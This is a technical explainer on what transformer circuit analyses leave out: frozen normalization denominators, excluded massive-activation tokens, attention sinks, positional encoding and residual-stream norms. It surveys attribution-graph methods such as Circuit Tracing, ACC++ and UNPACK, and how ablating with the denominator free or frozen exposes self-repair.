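# What circuit analyses of transformers leave out: normalization, attention sinks, massive activations, position and residual-stream norms

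## The parts of a transformer and how circuit analysis usually treats them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and internal activity to try to reconstruct the steps that lead to an output. They often present their findings as circuits, which are small sets of components that together carry out one task, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence.

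Published circuits usually consist of attention heads, neurons, or directions of internal activity found by a separately trained network. A transformer also rescales its internal vectors before each layer and needs some way to represent word order. At a few tokens, its vectors grow to many times their usual length, and a large share of its attention often goes to tokens that carry little meaning. Circuit analyses commonly hold these effects constant, drop the tokens where they are strongest, or average over them. Whether this loses anything depends on the model and the behaviour under study.

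### One token's path through the model

GPT-2 Small, a common test case in this field, has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers, or channels. Our example is the last token, "is", when the model receives the prompt "The capital of France is". The notation follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), with small changes.

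The embedding matrix W_E has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the row for "is" supplies the starting vector. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position in the text. The sum is the first state of the residual stream, the vector kept for each token. Every attention and MLP layer adds its output to this vector.

Each of the 12 layers begins with attention. Before attention runs, a normalization step makes a rescaled copy x̂ of the residual stream at every token. Attention takes this copy as input, and normalization leaves the stream itself unchanged. Engineers call this arrangement pre-norm. Some early transformers instead normalized the output of each block.

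An attention head multiplies the copies by three learned matrices, which gives each token i a query qᵢ = x̂ᵢW_Q, a key kᵢ = x̂ᵢW_K and a value vᵢ = x̂ᵢW_V. The score between token i and token j is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_h

where d_h is the length of the query vector. A causal mask removes every token that comes after i, so "is" can draw only on itself and the four tokens before it. The softmax function turns the remaining scores into positive weights:

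aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), with m running over the tokens up to i

The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, and adds it to the residual stream of token i. A head with a high weight on "France" would carry information about France to "is". The weights always sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing.

Many newer models drop the added position vector and instead use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key according to its position. Word order then affects the model only through the attention scores.

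The second half of the layer is the MLP. It takes a freshly normalized copy of the stream, x̂, and adds g(x̂W_in)W_out to the stream, where g is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The outputs of g are the neuron activations. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each layer, four times the width of the stream.

After the last layer, the model applies one more normalization and then the unembedding matrix W_U, which produces a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and "Paris" gets a high probability if the model predicts correctly.

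Layers only add to the residual stream, so its final state is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention head and MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built much of circuit analysis on this fact in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, and expand the network into a sum of paths from input to output. Ferrando and colleagues also write the logits as a sum with one term for each component, but their equation leaves out the final normalization, which a real model applies to the sum before computing the logits.

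### Normalization, and how much of it folds away

Two versions are in wide use. For a residual-stream vector x with d channels, LayerNorm computes

LayerNorm(x) = ((x − μ) / σ) ⊙ γ + β

μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ  and  σ = √( (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + ε )

Here μ is the mean over the channels of this one vector and σ its standard deviation. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel, γ and β are a learned scale and a learned bias, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use, skips the centring and normally has no bias:

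RMSNorm(x) = (x / rms(x)) ⊙ γ,  rms(x) = √( (1/d) Σ xᵢ² + ε )

The number that divides the vector, σ or rms(x), is the normalization denominator. It differs from token to token and from text to text.

Most of the formula can move into neighbouring weights without changing anything the model computes. Take a LayerNorm followed by a linear layer with weights W and bias b. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, the same as multiplying by the matrix M = I − (1/d)J, where J is a matrix full of ones. Multiplying by γ is a fixed diagonal matrix. Written out,

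LayerNorm(x)W + b = (1/σ) · x · [M diag(γ) W] + [βW + b]

Both square brackets contain only trained parameters, so an analyst can compute them once and then work without separate γ and β terms. TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting model activations, does this by default, according to its documentation page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*. In LayerNorm models, the library also removes the mean from all weights that write into the stream, since LayerNorm would subtract it anyway before later layers read the stream. The same step would change what an RMSNorm model computes, because RMSNorm never subtracts the mean and later layers can read it.

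The remaining factor, 1/σ, cannot be replaced by a fixed matrix, because doubling the input to a linear map doubles its output, while doubling the input to normalization leaves its output unchanged (ignoring ε). Elhage and colleagues contrast this with batch normalization, which uses fixed statistics after training and can therefore be folded completely into the weights. Ferrando and colleagues do fold all of LayerNorm into the next layer, on the stated condition that σ is treated as a constant. Their folded weights contain 1/σ, so they are valid only for one token in one text.

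Suppose the stream has two channels with values (1, 1), and RMSNorm is applied with γ = 1. The denominator is 1, so the next layer reads (1, 1). Now suppose some component adds (0, 6), making the stream (1, 7). The denominator rises to √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, and the next layer reads (0.2, 1.4). The first channel's normalized value has fallen from 1 to 0.2 although nothing wrote to that channel. In a real model, the same thing happens across hundreds or thousands of channels, mostly in much smaller amounts. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that normalization lets each component affect almost every component downstream through the scale.

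### The basic methods of circuit analysis

Researchers usually define a circuit as a subgraph of the model that accounts for its behaviour on a task. The subgraph consists of some of the model's components and the connections between them. To find a circuit, researchers estimate how much each component matters to the behaviour and keep those that matter most.

Ablation is the crudest way to estimate this. The researcher replaces a component's output with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its value on another input, and measures how the model's answer changes. Ferrando and colleagues warn that replacing an output with zero can push the network outside its normal range of activity. Later components sometimes compensate for part of the damage, which researchers call self-repair, so the measured change understates the ablated component's contribution.

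Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, one might copy a single activation from a run on "The capital of France is" into a run on "The capital of Italy is" and see whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". If it does, that activation carries information that the answer depends on. The model recomputes everything after the patched point, so patching measures the activation's total effect, including any effect through later layers.

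Direct logit attribution aims at something narrower, the part of a component's effect that reaches the logits without passing through any later attention or MLP layer. Baroni and colleagues set the true quantity and the estimate side by side. With r for the final residual stream and c for the component's output,

direct effect = Norm(r)W_U − Norm(r − c)W_U

direct logit attribution = (c / σ(r)) W_U, with centring and scale folded into W_U

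Direct logit attribution uses the denominator recorded with the component present. In the two-channel case, treat the normalized channels as the logits of two tokens and let c be (0, 6). Direct logit attribution then assigns the component 0 on the first token and 6/5 = 1.2 on the second. The component's direct effect, which takes into account how the denominator changes when the component is removed, is −0.8 on the first and +0.4 on the second. Baroni and colleagues compared the two measures for every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%.

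Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address the problem that single neurons and channels seldom correspond to one recognizable concept. An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses a dictionary of 3,072 features in its GPT-2 Small experiments, with at most 64 active at any token. SAEs are usually scored by variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared distance of the activations from their mean.

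### The usual treatment of five other parts

Freezing the normalization denominator means recording its value in one run and treating it as a constant from then on. Baroni and colleagues trace the practice through several studies from 2023 and 2024, and it remains standard in work on attribution graphs. These graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues compute for single prompts in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), show the linear influences between features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) both freeze normalization, attention and MLPs when computing such graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to diffusion models, lists frozen denominators and frozen attention probabilities among its working assumptions.

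The length, or norm, of the residual stream gets even less attention. Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner showed in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) that in many models it grows roughly exponentially over stretches of layers. Layers read only normalized copies of the stream, so the growth is easy to regard as unimportant. Some SAE training removes it entirely. Delisle and Tan note that OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 centre and normalize each token's activation before encoding it.

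Massive activations are extreme values in a few channels at a few tokens, most often the first in the text. Researchers commonly leave those tokens out. According to Delisle and Tan, three public collections of SAEs (Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope) exclude start, end and padding tokens, and a fourth, Qwen Scope, filters out activations with very large norms but doesn't state the cutoff. When Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) score SAEs in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, they discard the start token and then any token whose squared norm exceeds 20 times the median for the layer.

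An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Sinks and massive activations tend to fall on the same tokens. TransformerLens places a special start token before every text by default, on the grounds that heads often use the first position as a "resting position" and would otherwise lose information about the first real word. This precaution is sensible, but its rationale implies that a head attending to the first position is at rest and needs no explanation in a circuit.

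Analyses leave out positional encoding in several ways. Elhage and colleagues used a scheme in their small models that adds position information only to queries and keys, which keeps it out of the residual stream. RoPE also keeps it out. An analyst who freezes the attention weights also freezes the effect of position on them. Cagnetta and Acevedo, who study how activations correlate along a text, subtract the average activation at each position before they measure anything. At the embedding layer, this exactly removes an added position vector.

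| Part of the model | Usual treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization denominator | Frozen at the value from one run; centring, scale and bias folded into weights | Baroni and colleagues on earlier work; *DifFRACT* |
| Residual-stream norms | Ignored, or divided out before SAE training | OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, as Delisle and Tan describe them |
| Massive activations | Tokens excluded by position or by norm | Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, Qwen Scope; Cagnetta and Acevedo |
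| Attention sinks | Start token added and read as a resting place; attention weights frozen | TransformerLens; *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* |
| Positional encoding | Kept out of the residual stream, frozen inside the attention weights, or averaged away | Elhage and colleagues; Cagnetta and Acevedo |

### Why researchers simplify

The main reason is that attribution needs linearity to have a clear meaning. If a quantity is a sum of contributions, each source has a definite share and the shares add up to the total. If the sum is then divided by a number that depends on all the sources, the effect of removing two components together differs from the sum of the effects of removing each alone, and an analyst has to choose a rule for splitting the difference. Freezing that number makes the contributions additive again. In *DifFRACT*, the input to a target feature, minus a constant, equals the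 sum of the attributions from all its sources because every nonlinear quantity on the way has been fixed.

The denominator is also a mild nonlinearity. It is a single number for each token at each normalization step, and dividing by it scales every contribution equally, so their proportions stay the same. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a variable reweighting of the paths that pass through a given normalization, and they point out that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

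Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, reports that the LayerNorm denominator in GPT-2 Small varies little between texts, except at the first token and the end-of-text marker, where it is much larger. This is the best case for freezing the denominator, but it can still shift when a researcher ablates a large component, and a small shift can matter if the behaviour being studied is a small change in confidence. It also matters which value is used. Freezing each denominator at the value recorded from a run reproduces that run exactly, but the model broke when Heimersheim replaced every denominator with an average at once.

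The argument for excluding certain tokens is more practical. Researchers studying how a model represents a text's content have little interest in a start marker that is identical in every text, and they don't want it to dominate the measurements.

### Freezing, exclusion and dominated scores

These habits can hide computation in different ways, and the remedies differ too.

When an analyst freezes a quantity, the calculation keeps its correct value for that prompt but omits any effect a component has by changing it. For example, if the normalization denominator is frozen, a neuron that only altered that denominator would receive a score of zero. The totals can't reveal this omission, because they still add up by construction on the recorded prompt. Only an intervention that lets the frozen quantity change can show whether something was missing.

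Excluded tokens are left out of the analysis, but the model still uses them, and even a small number can matter a great deal. Cagnetta and Acevedo's rule drops at most 0.9% of tokens in any of their five models, yet in layers 6 to 15 of one of them, Qwen3-8B, the dropped tokens accounted for essentially all of the SAE's reconstruction error. They state the rule and its effect openly, and the exclusion is reasonable for their subject, correlation across ordinary text. It would be harder to defend in work that claimed to explain everything a layer does. They also clip extreme values in their main measurements, but their conclusions held when they repeated the measurements without clipping on one model, Gemma 2 9B.

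In a dominated score, a few huge values determine the average and the rest barely affect it, even though the analyst has not fixed or removed anything. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance in its activations. Nearly all of that variance lies along a single direction, which massive activations create. The same SAEs leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

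Researchers often exclude tokens to keep them from dominating a score, but this replaces one problem with the other. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 using only tokens of moderate norm. On such tokens, these SAEs did slightly better than standard ones. But when SAE reconstructions replaced the model's activations at every token, its prediction loss was 5.32 with the new SAEs and 4.11 with the standard ones.

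## Listing what an attribution graph holds fixed

Anyone who computes an attribution graph has to decide which quantities to treat as constants, so these graphs are useful for studying freezing. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described the current version of the method in March 2025 and documented these decisions in detail. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and most later tools follow the same steps.

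### Building the graph

The MLPs go first. A transcoder is a network that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using sparse features like those of an SAE. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

z(ℓ) = JumpReLU( x(ℓ) W_enc(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ z(k) W_dec(k→ℓ), with k running over the layers up to ℓ

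Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, z(ℓ) holds the feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, about 88 of which are active on an average token, and its normalized reconstruction error is about 11.5%.

The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every MLP but still runs attention normally. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

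To match the original model more closely, the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction on that prompt. They also fix all attention weights and normalization denominators at their values in the original model. Fixing these values is a small change in software, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes as detaching them so that no gradient flows through them. With the error terms and fixed values, the local replacement model exactly reproduces every activation and output of the original.

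The nodes of the graph are token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. An edge from feature s to feature t measures how much s adds to the input of t on this prompt. In words, it is the activation of s, multiplied by how strongly the vectors that s writes, once they have travelled to t, line up with the direction that t reads:

A(s→t) = z_s · Σ w_s(ℓ) J(ℓ) r_t, with ℓ running from the layer of s to the last layer before t

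The vector w_s(ℓ) is what s writes at layer ℓ per unit of activation, and r_t is the direction t reads. J(ℓ) is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives describing how a small change in the stream at layer ℓ, at the token position of s, would change the stream where t reads it. The software computes J with stop-gradients at the MLP outputs, attention patterns and denominators, so J leaves out any effect of s on these quantities.

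With those derivatives gone, J is a sum over routes through the network. At each layer, a route either stays on its token, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the recorded attention weight and the head's value and output matrices. The recorded denominators act as fixed scale factors, although the paper's expansion doesn't show them.

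One edge can therefore represent many attention heads and key–query pairs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reports that accounting for 90% of the attribution took 3.4 times as many heads and 16.1 times as many key–query pairs in ordinary GPT-2 as in a version trained to attend sparsely.

### Pruning and scoring

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to one. Calling the resulting matrix A, they add up influence along paths of every length:

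B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They keep the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold. They call the thresholds arbitrary, and other researchers choose different ones. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps 80% and 95%. Because the calculation uses absolute values, two large edges that cancel each other out both count as influential.

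Two scores measure how much the error terms obscure. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error terms, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. Nodes removed by pruning count as error. On one acronym prompt, the default pruning threshold left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

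These scores are still the usual measure. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) used them to compare four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. The design with the worst reconstruction came second on the replacement score. The paper attributes this to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for another design. A higher score may therefore mean only that the graph has more features to route influence through.

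Both scores also take the frozen quantities as given. Recorded attention weights never count as errors, so a graph could score 1.0 on both without explaining any of them.

Some omissions are easier to see. Error terms have no incoming edges, so a trace stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a garbled request for malware, which it refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, and the researchers could not find out what had activated the refusal features. The graphs also show only active features. If the model answers a question because something switched off a "can't answer" feature, that feature is missing from the graph unless the analyst adds it by hand.

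### Why an exact match on one prompt proves little

The local replacement model matches the original because its builders added error terms for whatever the transcoders missed. It would match even if the transcoder features never fired, since the error terms would then equal the full MLP outputs. *DifFRACT* reports that its local replacement model is exact on additional image generators, which is a good check on the code but does not test whether the features resemble the model's own computation.

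Frozen attention raises the same problem. Suppose that in "The capital of France is", a head at "is" places a weight of 0.8 on "France". Fixing that weight at 0.8 in the local model reproduces the head's output whether the head attends to "France" because it names a country or because it is the previous token. Distinguishing the two mechanisms requires another prompt or a change to the activations that the head reads. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

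*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) shows that an attribution graph can give the right output for the wrong reason. The paper splits a model's weights into small subcomponents and builds graphs from them. In one example, the model must predict ">" after "< u , v", and the graph includes layer 1 attention outputs at the last token. Removing these outputs from the model itself cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the graph cut it to 0.021 when the researchers used adversarially chosen masks on the subcomponents. When they set the masks by each subcomponent's estimated causal importance, the probability stayed at about 1.000, so the graph's prediction did not depend on outputs that the model needs.

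Perturbation is therefore the better test. For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on downstream features. The influence predicted by the graph and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The gap widened with every further layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged much more than their directions. They suspect that the missing normalization denominators are the cause.

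That is decent evidence for short chains of features and weak evidence for long ones. The experiments kept attention patterns frozen in the original model too, so they could not have detected an effect that works by redirecting attention. The researchers add that direct edges are nearly certain to pass a test of this kind, since the perturbation travels along the same fixed weights that define the edge. Only indirect effects, where one feature changes a second and the second changes a third, could show the graph to be wrong. To change the model's answer, they also often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values, though setting them to zero might have been expected to suffice.

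### Explaining why a head attends where it does

In some cases the frozen attention pattern is what needs explaining. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not how it picked out that token. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt and omits the step that identified B as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report that this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

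Part of the difficulty is that attention behaviours don't map one-to-one onto heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that could move information through any mixture of a layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. However, these features took their attention patterns from the model. A separate attempt to rebuild the patterns from matched pairs of simple query and key features did not reproduce them well.

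*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) decomposes attention scores more directly. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so writing each as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features.

The calculation begins with an SAE trained on the residual stream at each layer. At query token i, the SAE expresses the stream as active features fₘ with activations zₘ, plus a bias and a reconstruction error. It does the same at key token j with features fₙ. The researchers then pass each feature through a linear approximation of the normalization step. Multiplying out gives

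√d_h · sᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ zₘ zₙ (fₘ W_QK fₙᵀ) + terms that contain a bias or an error

where W_QK is the product of the head's query matrix and its transposed key matrix. The terms add up to the score, and the analyst reads through them from the largest down.

This explains one head's score. To know which heads are worth explaining, the researchers also split each edge of the graph by head. With transcoders the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they build the graph from the SAE features instead and connect only adjacent layers. Each edge can then pass through at most one head in sequence, and the share carried by head h is

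z_s z_t · (f_s W_V W_O f_tᵀ) · (attention weight of h from the token of t to the token of s)

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that carry "Sally" forward respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" feature from the keys of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when the researchers froze the attention of all the others. They think this is because later heads otherwise compensate. Freezing attention during an intervention can therefore make a small set of heads look more important than it is.

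A second example revealed a mechanism that nobody had predicted. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from the colour word to "banana" if the two fit, and another group does so if they clash. Haiku does not seem to work out the colour of bananas and then compare it with the colour in the question. Changing "yellow" features to "red" ones on the query side alone flipped the answer from yes to no.

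Because the graph now uses SAE features, its steps through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only close to the prompt under study. The features also don't express how RoPE brings position into the score, and the researchers set position aside in the Aunt Sally case. Finally, the list of feature pairs explains a single score, but the head's behaviour depends on how that score compares with the others. If a pair adds 3 to the score of "Sally" and 3 to the score of every other token, it ranks first on the list but has no effect on attention.

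### Tracing signals between heads

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, short for attention-causal communication, which handles this competition between tokens. The method aims to identify which earlier components made a given head attend to a given token. It works on the original model and needs no transcoder or SAE.

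The first step uses singular value decomposition to split W_QK into pairs of directions, one on the query side and one on the key side. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 such pairs. Each combination of an earlier component and a direction is a candidate signal, which adds a known amount c(j) to the score of every token j that the head could attend to.

ACC++ then rates the candidates by integrated gradients. It scales all the scores up gradually from zero to their true values and adds up each candidate's effect on the attention weight of the chosen token s along the way. Apart from a constant factor, the rating is

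∫₀¹ p_s(t) · [ c(s) − Σⱼ p_j(t) c(j) ] dt

where p_j(t) is the attention weight on token j when the scores are at fraction t of their true size. The bracket compares what the candidate adds to the chosen token with what it adds to the average token. A candidate that raises every score by 3 gets a rating of zero.

Next, ACC++ removes candidate signals in order of their rating, recomputing the softmax after each removal, until the attention weight falls below k/n, where n is the number of tokens available and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. In the earlier example, with five tokens and k = 2.5, it would remove signals until the weight on "France" fell from 0.8 to below 0.5. The removed signals become edges in the graph. ACC++ does this separately for the query side and the key side, then repeats it for each attention head it has reached. It folds RoPE's rotations into the token vectors, so the scores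 are correct, but the rotations never appear as a cause.

ACC++ graphs are small, averaging 215 edges in Gemma-2 2B on the standard task of indirect object identification, compared with 7,086 for the method's predecessor. In this task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should answer "Mary". The graphs also change with the wording. In GPT-2 Small, one head that copies the right name receives quite different signals depending on which name comes first, so a circuit averaged over both orders would blur two mechanisms. The labels on the signals deserve more caution, because an AI judge could tell texts that fit the label from random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, but for only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

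ACC++ cannot trace what causes an MLP to write a signal. Given "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", it finds that the MLP in layer 17 of Gemma-2 2B writes a signal that makes a later head attend to geographic associations at "Dallas", but it cannot trace that signal back any further. Its equations also hold the normalization denominator fixed when subtracting a signal and recomputing the softmax. This probably matters little for the signals that Franco and colleagues tested, because ablating some of them hardly changed the length of the residual vectors. It could matter more for a component with a very large output.

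Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, describe UNPACK, a method that does go through the MLPs. It passes credit backwards from the answer through each neuron's inputs and through a head's keys, queries and values. On GPT-2 Small, it gave the correct name the most credit on 97% of prompts in the same task. It divides each component by the recorded standard deviation of the full stream, so it also holds the denominator constant.

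| Method | Attention pattern | Normalization denominator | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Circuit Tracing* | Recorded, not explained | Recorded | Transcoder features plus a constant error |
| Kamath and colleagues | Scores split into feature pairs; competition between tokens left to manual inspection | Linear approximation | Gradients valid near the prompt |
| ACC++ | Explained, with the softmax recomputed | Not recomputed | Appear as sources, but not traced further back |
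| UNPACK | Scores split by earlier component | Recorded | Traced through each neuron's input |

### Tools from 2026 and the denominator

Public software has begun to include attention tracing. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a tool for Qwen3-1.7B in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The tool builds on work by the group OpenMOSS, and its graphs include attention features and list the query and key features behind each one.

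There has been no comparable work on the normalization denominator. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes it, and the open library *CLT-Forge* (2026) also computes its edges with frozen nonlinearities. *ADAG* (2026), which traces ordinary neurons without transcoders, treats the softmax as a constant multiplier and blocks gradients through queries and keys. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) folds the fixed part of LayerNorm into the weights and computes connections from the weights alone, which leaves out the input-dependent divisor. The announcement of the Qwen tool doesn't mention normalization. None of these sources describes a graph in which a component gets credit for changing the denominator.

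For now, an analyst has to test the effect of what the graph holds fixed outside the graph itself. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of self-repair in GPT-2 Small, ran its ablations once with the normalization denominators free to change and once with them frozen. A similar comparison is possible for most published circuits.

### Questions to ask of a published circuit

1. **Which values come from a recorded run?** Look for attention weights, denominators, error terms and the on–off state of neurons. Phrases such as "stop-gradient", "detach" and "linearize" usually mark the place.

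2. **What did the researchers leave out, and by what rule?** This covers tokens, inactive features and pruned edges. A completeness score should come with the pruning threshold and the number of active features.

3. **Do the parts add up, with normalization in the right place?** OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 normalize the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the stream. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that ignoring this step made the sum of the head contributions 3.05 times too large, and including it brought the ratio to 0.9999.

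4. **What kind of match does the paper report?** A match on many prompts without error terms is evidence about the mechanism. An exact match on one prompt, with error terms added, mostly shows that the arithmetic is right.

5. **What stayed frozen during the interventions?** If attention did, the experiment cannot rule out effects that pass through attention, and it may understate how far other heads compensate.

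6. **Did anyone test the individual features that the explanation relies on?** Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both looked like "green" and were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to red, and inhibiting the other did nothing. The inactive-looking one mattered when the question asked for green's hexadecimal colour code.

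7. **Could the behaviour depend on a frozen quantity?** A behaviour that consists in selecting one token from the context probably depends on attention patterns, and one that consists in a change of confidence may depend on the final denominator. In either case the key experiment is to repeat the intervention with that quantity free to change.

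## Testing for effects that pass through the normalization denominator

An analysis that freezes the normalization denominator misses any effect a component has by changing that denominator. To measure this effect, a researcher can ablate the component twice, once with the denominator free to change and once with it frozen, and compare the results.

Two 2024 studies made this comparison. One found that normalization produces part of what looks like self-repair. The other found that a small group of last-layer neurons changes a model's confidence largely by changing the denominator in the final normalization.

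### Running the ablation twice

Let r be the final residual stream at some token in a normal run and r′ the same vector after the ablation. Let S and S′ be the matching denominators. With the fixed parts of normalization folded into the unembedding matrix W_U, and leaving out a constant bias, the logits are

normal run: r W_U / S

ablation, denominator free: r′ W_U / S′

ablation, denominator frozen: r′ W_U / S

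The last two lines differ by r′ W_U (1/S′ − 1/S), the part of the effect that passes through the denominator. If this difference is close to zero on the texts under study, freezing the denominator barely changed the measured effect of that component.

The researcher has to decide which denominators to freeze. GPT-2 Small has 25 normalization steps, two in each layer and one at the end. For a neuron in the last MLP, the only later denominator is the one in the final step. For an earlier component, freezing only the final denominator isolates the denominator's effect at the output, while freezing every later one also stops the component from rescaling later layers' inputs through their denominators. Freezing a denominator in a middle layer gives the next layer a vector of a length that normalization would never produce. This matters less at the final step, since only a linear map follows.

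The choice of output measure matters too. Changing the final denominator multiplies all the logits by the same factor, again apart from the constant bias, so it leaves their order alone. A test that only checks whether the model's top answer is still correct would find nothing. Entropy, loss and the probability of the correct token all respond to such a change. (Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, so a confident prediction has low entropy.)

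### Self-repair through the final normalization

Self-repair was a known problem by 2023. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts. The effect was strongest when they ablated middle layers, and later layers then restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers held the final normalization denominator fixed and summed the responses of later attention and MLP layers, so their total excluded any repair by normalization.

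In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. They measured direct effects with the denominator from the normal run, so these are what we earlier called direct logit attributions. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

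Their derivation takes the simplest case, a head with no attention or MLP layer after it. Let u be the column of W_U for the correct token, and let Δh be the change in the head's output. Then

logit = (r · u) / S

new logit = ((r + Δh) · u) / S′ = (S/S′) · (logit + ΔDE), with ΔDE = (Δh · u) / S

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The second term is the expected loss, slightly rescaled, and the first term offsets part of it. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation removes all of it. If S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. With the denominator frozen it would fall by 0.50, so normalization offsets 0.19 of the loss. A 2% change in the denominator can offset this much because it rescales the whole logit,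 which is 20 times as large as the head's direct effect.

Here every logit has grown by 2%, including those of wrong answers, and no other component has taken over the head's function. The gap between the correct token's logit and any other token's also grows by 2%, so this kind of repair mostly helps a prediction that was already well ahead.

For the logit to recover, S has to be larger than S′, which means that the ablation must shrink the residual stream. Removing an output h changes the squared length of the stream from ‖r‖² to

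‖r − h‖² = ‖r‖² − 2 r · h + ‖h‖²

The stream shrinks if r · h is more than half of ‖h‖², that is, if the head's output points broadly the same way as the rest of the stream. This is likely when the head strongly promotes the correct token, because other components probably promote it too.

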